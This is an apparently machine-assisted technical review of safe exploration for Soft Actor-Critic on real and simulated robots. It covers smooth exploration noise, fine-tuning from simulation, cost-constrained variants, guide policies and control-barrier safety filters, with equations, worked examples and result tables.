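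Raffin and colleagues measured smoothness with a *continuity cost*, which is 0 if the action never changes and 100 if it jumps from one limit to the other at every step. Actions drawn independently and uniformly at random would score 16.7. The table shows averages over ten runs of a million steps on two simulated walkers.

| Noise | Ant: return | Ant: continuity cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: continuity cost |
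|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 2.0 | 1,661 | 1.8 |
| Fresh at every step | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| gSDE, new every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, new every 64 steps | 3,160 | 3.5 | 2,476 | 2.0 |
| gSDE, new every episode | 3,044 | 2.6 | 2,503 | 1.8 |

Drawing new noise every eight steps reduced the continuity cost by about a quarter on Ant and a third on Hopper, with no loss of return. Removing the noise made the movements smoothest but lowered Hopper's return by about a third, which is good evidence that too little randomness leads to worse policies. Keeping the same noise for a whole episode also lowered Ant's return, because the agent tried fewer things.

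On the real neck, the team trained SAC with gSDE for two hours. As a baseline, they trained ordinary SAC for the same time, with a filter that removed rapid changes from its commands. Both controllers followed a test path to within about 3 millimetres on average, but the filtered one was nearly twice as jittery. Using SAC with gSDE, a real four-legged robot also learned to walk in about eight hours, and a remote-controlled car learned to drive round a track in less than half an hour. The team did not compare gSDE with ordinary noise in those two experiments.

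Kim and colleagues use a method that needs less computation and suits training with thousands of simulated robots. They draw one noise vector and repeat it for a random number of steps, usually few but occasionally many. Without the repetition, SAC learned more slowly and scored lower, which fits the earlier point that independent noise largely cancels out.

Smooth noise has its own risk for robots that tip over quickly. At 30 steps a second, eight steps of similar noise amount to a steady push lasting about a quarter of a second. Such a robot may survive nudges in alternating directions but not a push that long.

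### How a trained policy becomes random again

Starting with a trained actor removes most of the early randomness, but the settings for further training can bring it back. Suppose a policy finishes simulation with a temperature of 0.05 and a σ of 0.05, which makes k 20 in the quadratic example. The engineer loads the actor and critics onto the real robot, but the program resets the temperature to 1. The best σ for that temperature is √(1/20), or 0.22, more than four times as wide. At the usual learning rate of 0.0003, the temperature needs about 10,000 updates to get back to 0.05. If the program also replaces the critics with untrained ones, no learned reward estimates counteract the entropy bonus, and the actor drifts towards a uniform distribution.

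A high target entropy has a similar but lasting effect. A σ of 0.05 corresponds to −1.58 nats per action dimension. If the target is −1, automatic tuning raises the temperature until σ is about 0.09, nearly twice as wide. The engineer should carry over the temperature along with the networks and set the target no higher than the trained policy's entropy. The engineer must also remove any uniform warm-up.

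Untrained critics can ruin a good policy in another way. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, explain that a policy copied from demonstrations is not the best one according to a random critic, so the actor quickly abandons it. Their remedy is to change what SAC's bonus rewards. Up to a constant, the ordinary entropy bonus penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a uniform one. XQCfD penalises the divergence from the demonstrated policy π_demo instead, which changes the Boltzmann formula to

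$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{demo}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

If the critics value all actions equally, the best policy is uniform in ordinary SAC but matches the demonstrated policy in XQCfD. A high temperature therefore keeps XQCfD's agent close to the demonstrated policy. XQCfD also trains the critics on the demonstrations before online training begins.

In tests on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, most with 200 demonstrations each, the researchers restored the ordinary entropy bonus and changed nothing else. On six tasks, the agent completely unlearned the demonstrated behaviour and did not recover. On the other five, the demonstrated policy started with a low success rate, so there was less performance to lose. This is the clearest evidence so far that an entropy bonus can destroy a competent policy, although the tests were simulated and measured successes rather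 than accidents.

Staying close to the demonstrations limits improvement. When Palenicek and colleagues raised the temperature, performance dropped less at the start of practice, but weak policies then improved less. XQCfD was the only method that succeeded at the hardest task, stacking three cubes, but it raised the demonstrated policy's success rate by only 10 per cent.

XQCfD's network design also needs care on a fragile machine. It makes the policy learned from demonstrations nearly uniform in states far from those demonstrations, so that the agent can explore there. This is sensible for a robot arm that has missed a cube, but a walking robot that has slipped into an unfamiliar posture would act most randomly just when it needs to recover its balance.

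### From simulation to real robots

As and colleagues worked out how to continue SAC's training on real robots without losing what it had learned in simulation. The overrated actions described earlier can start a spiral, because they take the robot into states that the critics know even less about. Their analysis bounds how far an error e in the critic's weights can distort one update of the actor:

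$$\text{distortion} \le \beta_\pi\,\lVert C\rVert\,q^M\,\lVert e\rVert.$$

Here β_π is the actor's learning rate, C measures how strongly the actor's gradient depends on the critic, M is the number of critic updates before each actor update, and q is the fraction of the error that remains after one critic update. If q is 0.9, 12 per cent of the error remains after 20 updates.

They therefore updated the actor once for every 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. The actor changes about 600 times more slowly than it would with one update per critic update and a learning rate of 0.0003. Because the entropy bonus acts through the actor's updates, this should also slow any return to randomness, though the experiments didn't vary the temperature or the target entropy.

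The other safeguard is to collect data with the trained policy, without updating it, before any learning on the real machine. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this to keep early updates from overwriting useful behaviour. As and colleagues collected 5,000 steps this way on the robot arm and the Go1, and 1,250 on the race car. This made learning more stable on the Go1 and the car, but the arm did well without it. Alternatively, half of each training batch can come from simulation at first, with that share falling to zero over five episodes. When real data made up most of the batches from the start, learning was faster but less stable.

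With these changes, the arm grasped and lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training. The Go1 became steadier when given commands it had not practised in simulation, and the car parked faster and more precisely. The initial policy still has to be good enough. Go1 policies trained on 128 and 8,192 randomised copies of the simulator earned about the same reward in simulation, but the one trained on 128 was less stable on the real robot.

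Starting from a trained policy can also make it harder to learn new behaviour. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of continuing from a pretrained policy. One copies the policy's behaviour into a freshly initialised network, while the other freezes parts of the network during pretraining and unfreezes them for online training. On a simulated running task that required a lot of adaptation, the fresh network scored 46.3 and the unfrozen one 14.7. However, the copying matches only the policy's mean action. A new SAC actor trained this way could keep its untrained σ of about 1, so the engineer would have to set a small σ₀ again.

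Imitation can also narrow the policy too far. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied agents that no longer have their original data but keep imitating their own recent behaviour. The agents' actions became less and less varied, and the critics had too little to learn from. Keeping the pretrained behaviour model fixed worked much better.

### Demonstrations and human corrections

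HIL-SERL, which uses SAC to learn from demonstrations and a person's corrections, combines several of these measures on real robot arms. According to *Physical AI*, the program keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's own experience, adds the corrections to both, and draws half of each training batch from each store. If the first store holds 3,000 steps and the second holds 30,000, the program uses each step in the first store ten times as often as each step in the second. A classifier that recognises success provides the reward.

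Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* describes how to train a policy like this in a few hours while a person guides exploration and corrects unsafe behaviour. A user's published settings for one such arm, *banana in pot hilserl*, start the temperature at 0.01, a hundredth of the usual default.

Human corrections can mislead the critics. If a person always catches the arm just before it hits the table, moving fast towards the table never leads to a collision in the stored data. The critics may then assign this movement a high value, and the robot will depend on the person to stop it. Raffin and colleagues avoided this with their remote-controlled car by ending the episode whenever the safety driver stepped in, so the car lost the reward it would have earned by driving on.

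The person also has to react quickly enough. At the Minitaur's control rate, the robot would take about 11 more actions before someone with a half-second reaction time could stop it. That delay is usually acceptable for an arm that moves slowly above a table, but a small robot that had started to tip over would already have fallen.

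## Can cost constraints and safety filters make exploration safe?

A person supervising a robot can stop it only if they see the danger in time, but cost limits and safety filters don't depend on anyone's reactions. An agent with a cost limit learns to keep its unsafe events below a set number, while a safety filter checks each action and replaces an unsafe one before it reaches the motors. A filter can protect the machine from the first step, but its designer must already know a lot about the danger. A cost limit requires less knowledge but does little until the agent has learned what is dangerous.

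### A second critic for cost

*SAC-Lagrangian* adds a cost limit to SAC. The team behind *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* developed it with a limit on each time step. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, describe a version that limits the total:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]\ge\bar{\mathcal H}\;\text{ for every } t,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le C_{\max}.$$

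Here c is the cost of a step and C_max is the limit. The algorithm trains a critic Q_r for reward and entropy bonuses, and another critic Q_c for future cost. The temperature α defends the minimum entropy, as in ordinary SAC, and a second multiplier κ defends the cost limit. The actor minimises

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\kappa\,Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

and κ, which can't go below zero, minimises

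$$J(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\,(C_{\max}-Q_c(s,a))\big].$$

Gradient descent therefore raises κ when the predicted cost is above the limit and lowers it when the predicted cost is below. With the critics held fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\kappa\,Q_c(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Safety depends on the ratio of the safety multiplier κ to the temperature α. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but one adds 1 to the expected cost. To make that action a million times less likely than the other, κ has to be 13.8 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.14 at a temperature of 0.01. An agent that starts at the default temperature of 1 therefore needs a κ a hundred times larger than it will need once the temperature has fallen to 0.01.

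A cost constraint is unlikely to make exploration safe early in training. An untrained cost critic predicts costs near zero, which is below any reasonable limit, so the first updates lower the multiplier κ. It starts to rise only when the critic has been trained on enough unsafe events to predict a cost above the limit.

### When the entropy target doesn't fit the safe set

Take one action number between −1 and 1, and suppose that only an interval of width w is safe. A policy that never leaves the interval has an entropy of at most log w. The usual target of −1 nat therefore requires w to be at least e⁻¹, or 0.37. In a narrower interval, a policy can meet the target only by taking some unsafe actions. If it takes them with probability q and spreads its actions as evenly as possible inside and outside the interval, its entropy is

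$$\mathcal H=-(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{w}-q\log\frac{q}{2-w}.$$

Setting this equal to −1 gives the smallest possible share of unsafe actions.

| Width of the safe interval | Highest entropy of a safe policy (nats) | Smallest unsafe share that meets a target of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | −1.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | 11.5% |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 25% |

SAC's squashed Gaussian needs a wider interval because it has tails. A Gaussian that meets the entropy target in the middle of the range puts about 4 per cent of its samples outside an interval of width 0.37. Reducing that to one in a million would require an interval about 0.8 wide.

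A cost limit above zero allows some unsafe steps. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the discount is 0.99, an unsafe share of 11.5 per cent gives an expected cost of 11.5, which is within a limit of 15. Under a limit of 10, no policy satisfies both constraints, and α and κ both keep rising. If they rise in proportion, κ/α stays the same and the agent gets no safer. Meanwhile the influence of the reward, Q_r/α, shrinks towards zero, so the agent gradually stops doing its task.

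The entropy constraint averages over states, so a few states with a narrow range of safe actions do little harm. The constraint conflicts seriously with safety in machines that need precision nearly all the time. If eight joints each have a safe action range 0.2 wide, a safe policy has an entropy of at most −12.9 nats, which is below the usual target of −8.

Yang and colleagues recommend setting a relatively low minimum entropy in safety-critical tasks, or setting none. This removes the conflict late in training but, like any lower entropy target, has little effect on the first actions.

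Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, leave out the target and choose the temperature by its effect on both reward and cost. Their method resembles Meta-SAC, with a cost term added to what the temperature maximises:

$$\max_{0<\alpha\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_r(s_0,\mu)-\kappa\,(Q_c(s_0,\mu)-C_{\max})\big],$$

where μ is the updated actor's deterministic action in a starting state s₀. The algorithm also adjusts the cost limit during training, because a badly chosen limit leads to a poor policy and finding a good one takes repeated trials. With this method, a real robot arm learned to pour coffee from a mug into a cup, a task in which a spill or a collision counted as a violation. Adjusting the limit makes sense when nobody knows what number to choose. But an engineer who has promised at most one collision per thousand hours can't let the algorithm move that figure.

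### How a safe average hides disastrous episodes

SAC-Lagrangian limits the *expected* cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit often. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent takes two steps, and at each one it can either move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, with no reward or cost. The limit on expected cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81 per cent of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2, which is over the limit.

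*Worst-case SAC* limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead. This quantity is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). A designer who cares about the worst tenth sets the risk level ε to 0.1. The algorithm trains one network to predict the mean of the future cost and another to predict its variance V, treats the cost as Gaussian, and computes

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon=Q_c(s,a)+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\big)}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{V(s,a)},$$

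where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At ε = 0.1 the fraction is about 1.75. A policy with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 then scores 18.8, and one with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 13.8. With a limit of 15, SAC-Lagrangian accepts both policies. Worst-case SAC accepts only the steadier one, despite its higher average.

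The team trained agents to steer a simulated robot past a hazard, with a cost limit of 15, and then ran each type of agent for 300 test episodes.

| Agent | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 49.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst-case SAC, ε = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
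| Worst-case SAC, ε = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on average, but its worst episodes had two and a half times the cost of plain SAC's. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for 99 per cent of its total cost, so the rest had almost none. Worst-case SAC at ε = 0.1 kept even the worst tenth under the limit but gave up some reward to do so. These results come from three training runs per agent on one simple task, though the pattern is what the theory predicts.

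The Gaussian assumption is weakest for rare accidents. Suppose one episode in 100 costs 1,000 and the others cost nothing. The worst 1 per cent of episodes then cost 1,000 on average, but the Gaussian formula gives about 275.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, drop this assumption. Their cost critic learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly, and the algorithm averages those in the upper tail. They also change how the safety multiplier learns. In worst-case SAC, κ depends on the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the risk early in training, the penalty stays too small. Safe Langevin SAC uses the costs of recent episodes instead:

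$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\eta\,(\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon[\text{recent episodes}]-C_{\max})\big),$$

where η is a learning rate. This fixes the problem of a multiplier that falls while the robot is crashing. It can't fix the other half of the problem, because the actor still learns from the cost critic which actions to avoid. A large κ multiplied by a critic that gives every action the same cost favours none of them. (The "Langevin" in the name refers to random noise that the algorithm adds to the reward critics' weights, not to the robot's actions.)

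On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest average cost in seven, counting one tie, and its average was below the limit in all ten. SAC-Lagrangian's average exceeded the limit in four tasks and worst-case SAC's in one. On the one-legged Hopper, Safe Langevin SAC's cost was 12.5 ± 23.4, so some results must have been above the limit even though the average was below it. In a driving simulator with a stricter limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to unpredictable traffic. The ten-task comparison used deterministic actions after training, so it measures the safety of the finished policies and provides little evidence about the safety of exploration.

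### A guide trained beforehand

An agent could avoid many early violations if it had a safe policy to fall back on. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train such a policy, the *guide*, in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable. The guide is trained with costs and a bonus for covering distance, but no task reward. A new agent, the *student*, then learns the real task. It controls the robot at the start of each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe event until the episode ends.

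The student also learns to imitate the guide, and the safety multiplier κ sets how strongly. With the critics fixed and the current step's imitation bonus written separately, the student's best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)^{\kappa/(\alpha+\kappa)}\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\kappa\,Q_c(s,a)}{\alpha+\kappa}\right).$$

When κ is zero, this is SAC's ordinary Boltzmann policy. When κ is nine times the temperature, the exponent on the guide's policy is 0.9 and the student stays close to it. As the student becomes safe, κ falls and the guide has less influence. But if κ starts near zero, imitation is weak at first, and the early protection comes almost entirely from the takeover.

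On three simulated navigation tasks with ten runs each, guided exploration stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the real task. SAC-Lagrangian without a guide exceeded the limit early on, and on the hardest task it never became safe. Training SAC-Lagrangian beforehand and letting it continue didn't solve the problem either. The takeover was essential because students that collected all the data themselves exceeded the limit early in training. Students that learned only from the guide's actions stayed safe but didn't find the best policy.

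The takeover relies on these tasks tolerating a few unsafe steps per episode. A guide that steps in after the first unsafe event can help a robot that has driven into a marked zone, but not a walking robot whose first unsafe event is a fall.

Yang and colleagues also trained a guide that maximised only the entropy of its actions within the cost limit. It was safe but explored little, probably because random movements cancel out. In *CEM*, Yang and Spaan (2023) instead train an exploration policy to maximise the entropy of the *states* it visits, again under a cost limit. Their algorithm estimates this entropy from the distances between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, so the agent is rewarded for reaching new places rather than for moving randomly in one spot.

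### Stopping a random action at a wall

A filter needs a rule for how close to danger is too close. A *control barrier function* h provides one. It is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-c\,h.$$

Suppose a wheeled robot is 0.1 metres from a wall, and its action a is its speed towards the wall, between −1 and 1 metres per second. The margin h is the distance to the wall, so it shrinks at rate a. With c = 2 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 0.2. If an untrained actor proposes 0.7, the filter executes 0.2, the nearest permitted speed. The filter leaves a proposal of −0.5, away from the wall, unchanged.

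At 20 steps per second, one step at this speed leaves the robot 9 cm from the wall, and the highest permitted speed drops to 0.18 m/s. Even if the actor proposes full speed ahead at every step, the distance to the wall shrinks by 10 per cent each time and never reaches zero. In this example, the robot doesn't hit the wall however random the agent's actions are.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) puts such a filter behind SAC. When there are several obstacles and the action consists of several numbers, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the smallest change to the action that satisfies every condition. It also learns from data how far the machine's behaviour departs from its model, and leaves a margin for that error. For example, if a slope could add up to 0.1 metres per second to the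 machine's speed towards the wall, the highest permitted speed at 10 cm from the wall falls from 0.2 to 0.1 metres per second.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot that drove around obstacles and on a simulated car in a line of five, where the agent had to keep its distance from the cars ahead and behind. No violations occurred during training. That is a much stronger result than any cost-limited agent achieved, but the filter also had much more information, since it knew the equations of motion apart from a small disturbance.

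### The executed action no longer follows the policy

SAC computes entropy from the actions it samples, but with a filter the agent may execute different ones. In the wall example, an untrained actor that proposes speeds uniformly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The filter changes the 40 per cent of proposals above 0.2 to exactly 0.2. Because that single value now has positive probability, the executed speeds have no ordinary density, and their continuous entropy is minus infinity.

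Emam and colleagues give the critic the executed action and keep the proposal in the entropy term. Writing F(s,a) for the filter's output, the soft value becomes

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,F(s,a))-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

As a side effect, the agent's proposed actions can meet an entropy target of −1 even if the executed actions stay within an interval of width 0.2, so the target no longer conflicts with the safe set.

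It also has a drawback, because the agent now earns an entropy bonus for randomness that the filter removes. All proposals between 0.2 and 1 lead to the same executed speed and therefore have the same value, so the bonus favours spreading proposals across that whole blocked region. The robot then drives at the highest permitted speed far more often than the value of that speed justifies. Suppose every lower speed is worth 1 point more. At a temperature of 1, the chance of executing the limit is still

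$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+1.2\,e}\approx 20\%.$$

Combining a high temperature with a safety filter keeps the machine at the edge of the safe region, where an error in the filter does the most harm.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, take another approach. They remove the unsafe actions from the policy and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, then use this *renormalised* policy in the critics' targets. In the wall example, its entropy would be log 1.2, or 0.18 nats. But their filter executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, so the robot would drive at 0.2 in 40 per cent of steps, while the renormalised policy picks that exact speed with probability zero. The critics would still be learning about a slightly different agent from the one in control. (Their printed target also subtracts the entropy bonus where their own definition of the soft value adds it, which is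 probably a misprint.)

Leaving the filter out of the learning can be worse. Cai and colleagues trained a version of SAC whose actions passed through the filter but whose critic targets used the unfiltered policy. It was about as safe as the full method, but partway through training its errors grew out of control and its scores collapsed. Emam's team found that several runs in the car task learned nothing useful when the agent had to treat the filter as an unexplained part of its environment. The same omission made little difference in their obstacle task, where the filter intervened smoothly around the round obstacles. In the car task, the filter could make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

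A filter can also distort what the agent learns about its task. After training around one set of obstacles, Emam's agent reached the goal in only 17 per cent of 200 new layouts, because its critic had learned low values for the places where the old obstacles had stood. Leaving the filter's future interventions out of the critic's targets raised the success rate to 63 per cent, while the filter still checked every action.

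### Guardian and directional constraints

Cai and colleagues propose *Guardian*, a filter that uses a rule marking each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. They tested it on Atari games and measured safety mainly by how many steps an agent ran before its first violation. In Seaquest, the median was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the best of four alternatives, one of which had no filter.

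That is an improvement, but the rule probably missed some dangers in this test, since a filter that caught every unsafe action would prevent even the first violation. Atari is also a poor fit for a filter that picks the nearest safe action. Its actions are joystick positions and button presses, and it is unclear whether "fire" is nearer to "left" or to "up".

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies ATACOM, an existing filter for continuous robot movements. As a robot nears a boundary, the original ATACOM weakens movement both toward and away from it. In the wall example, a robot 10 cm from the wall would have as much difficulty backing away as driving forward, so an exploring agent can linger near the danger. The directional version first checks whether an action would bring the robot closer to the boundary,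 and leaves the action unchanged if not.

They trained SAC with and without the filter, using 15 seeds per task. They measured violations by adding up how far the robot exceeded its limits in each episode, which reflects the size of violations rather than their number. With directional constraints, this total stayed close to zero throughout training. Unconstrained SAC still broke the limits at the end of training in two tasks, a drone tracking a moving target and a robot arm playing air hockey through acceleration commands, and this helped it perform somewhat better than constrained SAC. When the arm received velocity commands, the best policy happened to be safe even without constraints. On a harder version with a full-sized industrial arm, SAC learned the task only with the constraints.

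Directional constraints generally reduced violations compared with the original filter or left them about the same, except in the first epochs of training, when they allowed the agent to move more freely. In a variant that learns the constraints from data, Magliano and colleagues also fixed the safety threshold and removed the unconstrained warm-up, which is the same kind of phase as SAC's usual uniform warm-up. The agent then learned faster and more safely, and they credit most of the safety gain to the shorter unconstrained phase.

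### When the designer's knowledge is wrong

Each of these methods relies on something that the designer supplies before training.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, worst-case SAC, Safe Langevin SAC | A cost signal and a limit | The agent ignores any danger that has no cost |
| Guided exploration | A training setting with the same actions and the same costs for the same behaviour | The guide takes over and makes a mistake of its own |
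| Barrier function | A model of the machine, a function h and a bound on the model's error | The machine drifts past the boundary although every check succeeds |
| Guardian | A rule that permits at least one action in every state | The filter permits a harmful action, or has none left to choose |
| Directional constraints | A model and the constraints, or data to learn the constraints from | Small violations where the model leaves something out |

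The last row describes an observed failure. On the industrial arm, faster movements caused small violations because the filter's model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller. The guide's guarantee is also conditional. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the training setting is also safe in the real task, provided the expected costs carry over and the real limit is no stricter. A simulator that models friction incorrectly breaks the condition on expected costs.

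Errors can be much larger when a machine needs time to stop. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, and its filter brakes at the last moment that still avoids a wall. If the filter assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it brakes 25 metres from the wall:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{20^2}{2\times 8}=25.$$

On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. It reaches the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 metres per second, which is 51 km/h. The filter had calculated that the car was safe at every moment before braking.

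If no action satisfies the barrier condition, a filter cannot provide a safe one. Emam's filter then relaxes the condition by as little as possible, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Preventing it requires a *backup controller*, such as full braking or an emergency landing, and a barrier function that keeps the machine in states from which the backup still works. This is easy for a robot that drives slowly, since it can stop. But a walking robot can fall if it stops mid-stride, and a reliable backup may be as hard to build as the walking controller.

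A more random agent also needs its safety filter to intervene more often. For the earlier robot, whose eight joints must all stay within the middle half of their range, a filter corrects about 498 of the 500 actions in an episode if the agent samples them uniformly. With an initial standard deviation of 0.15, it corrects about one. If one intervention in 1,000 goes wrong, the uniform agent fails on average about once every two episodes, compared with once every thousand for the narrower one.
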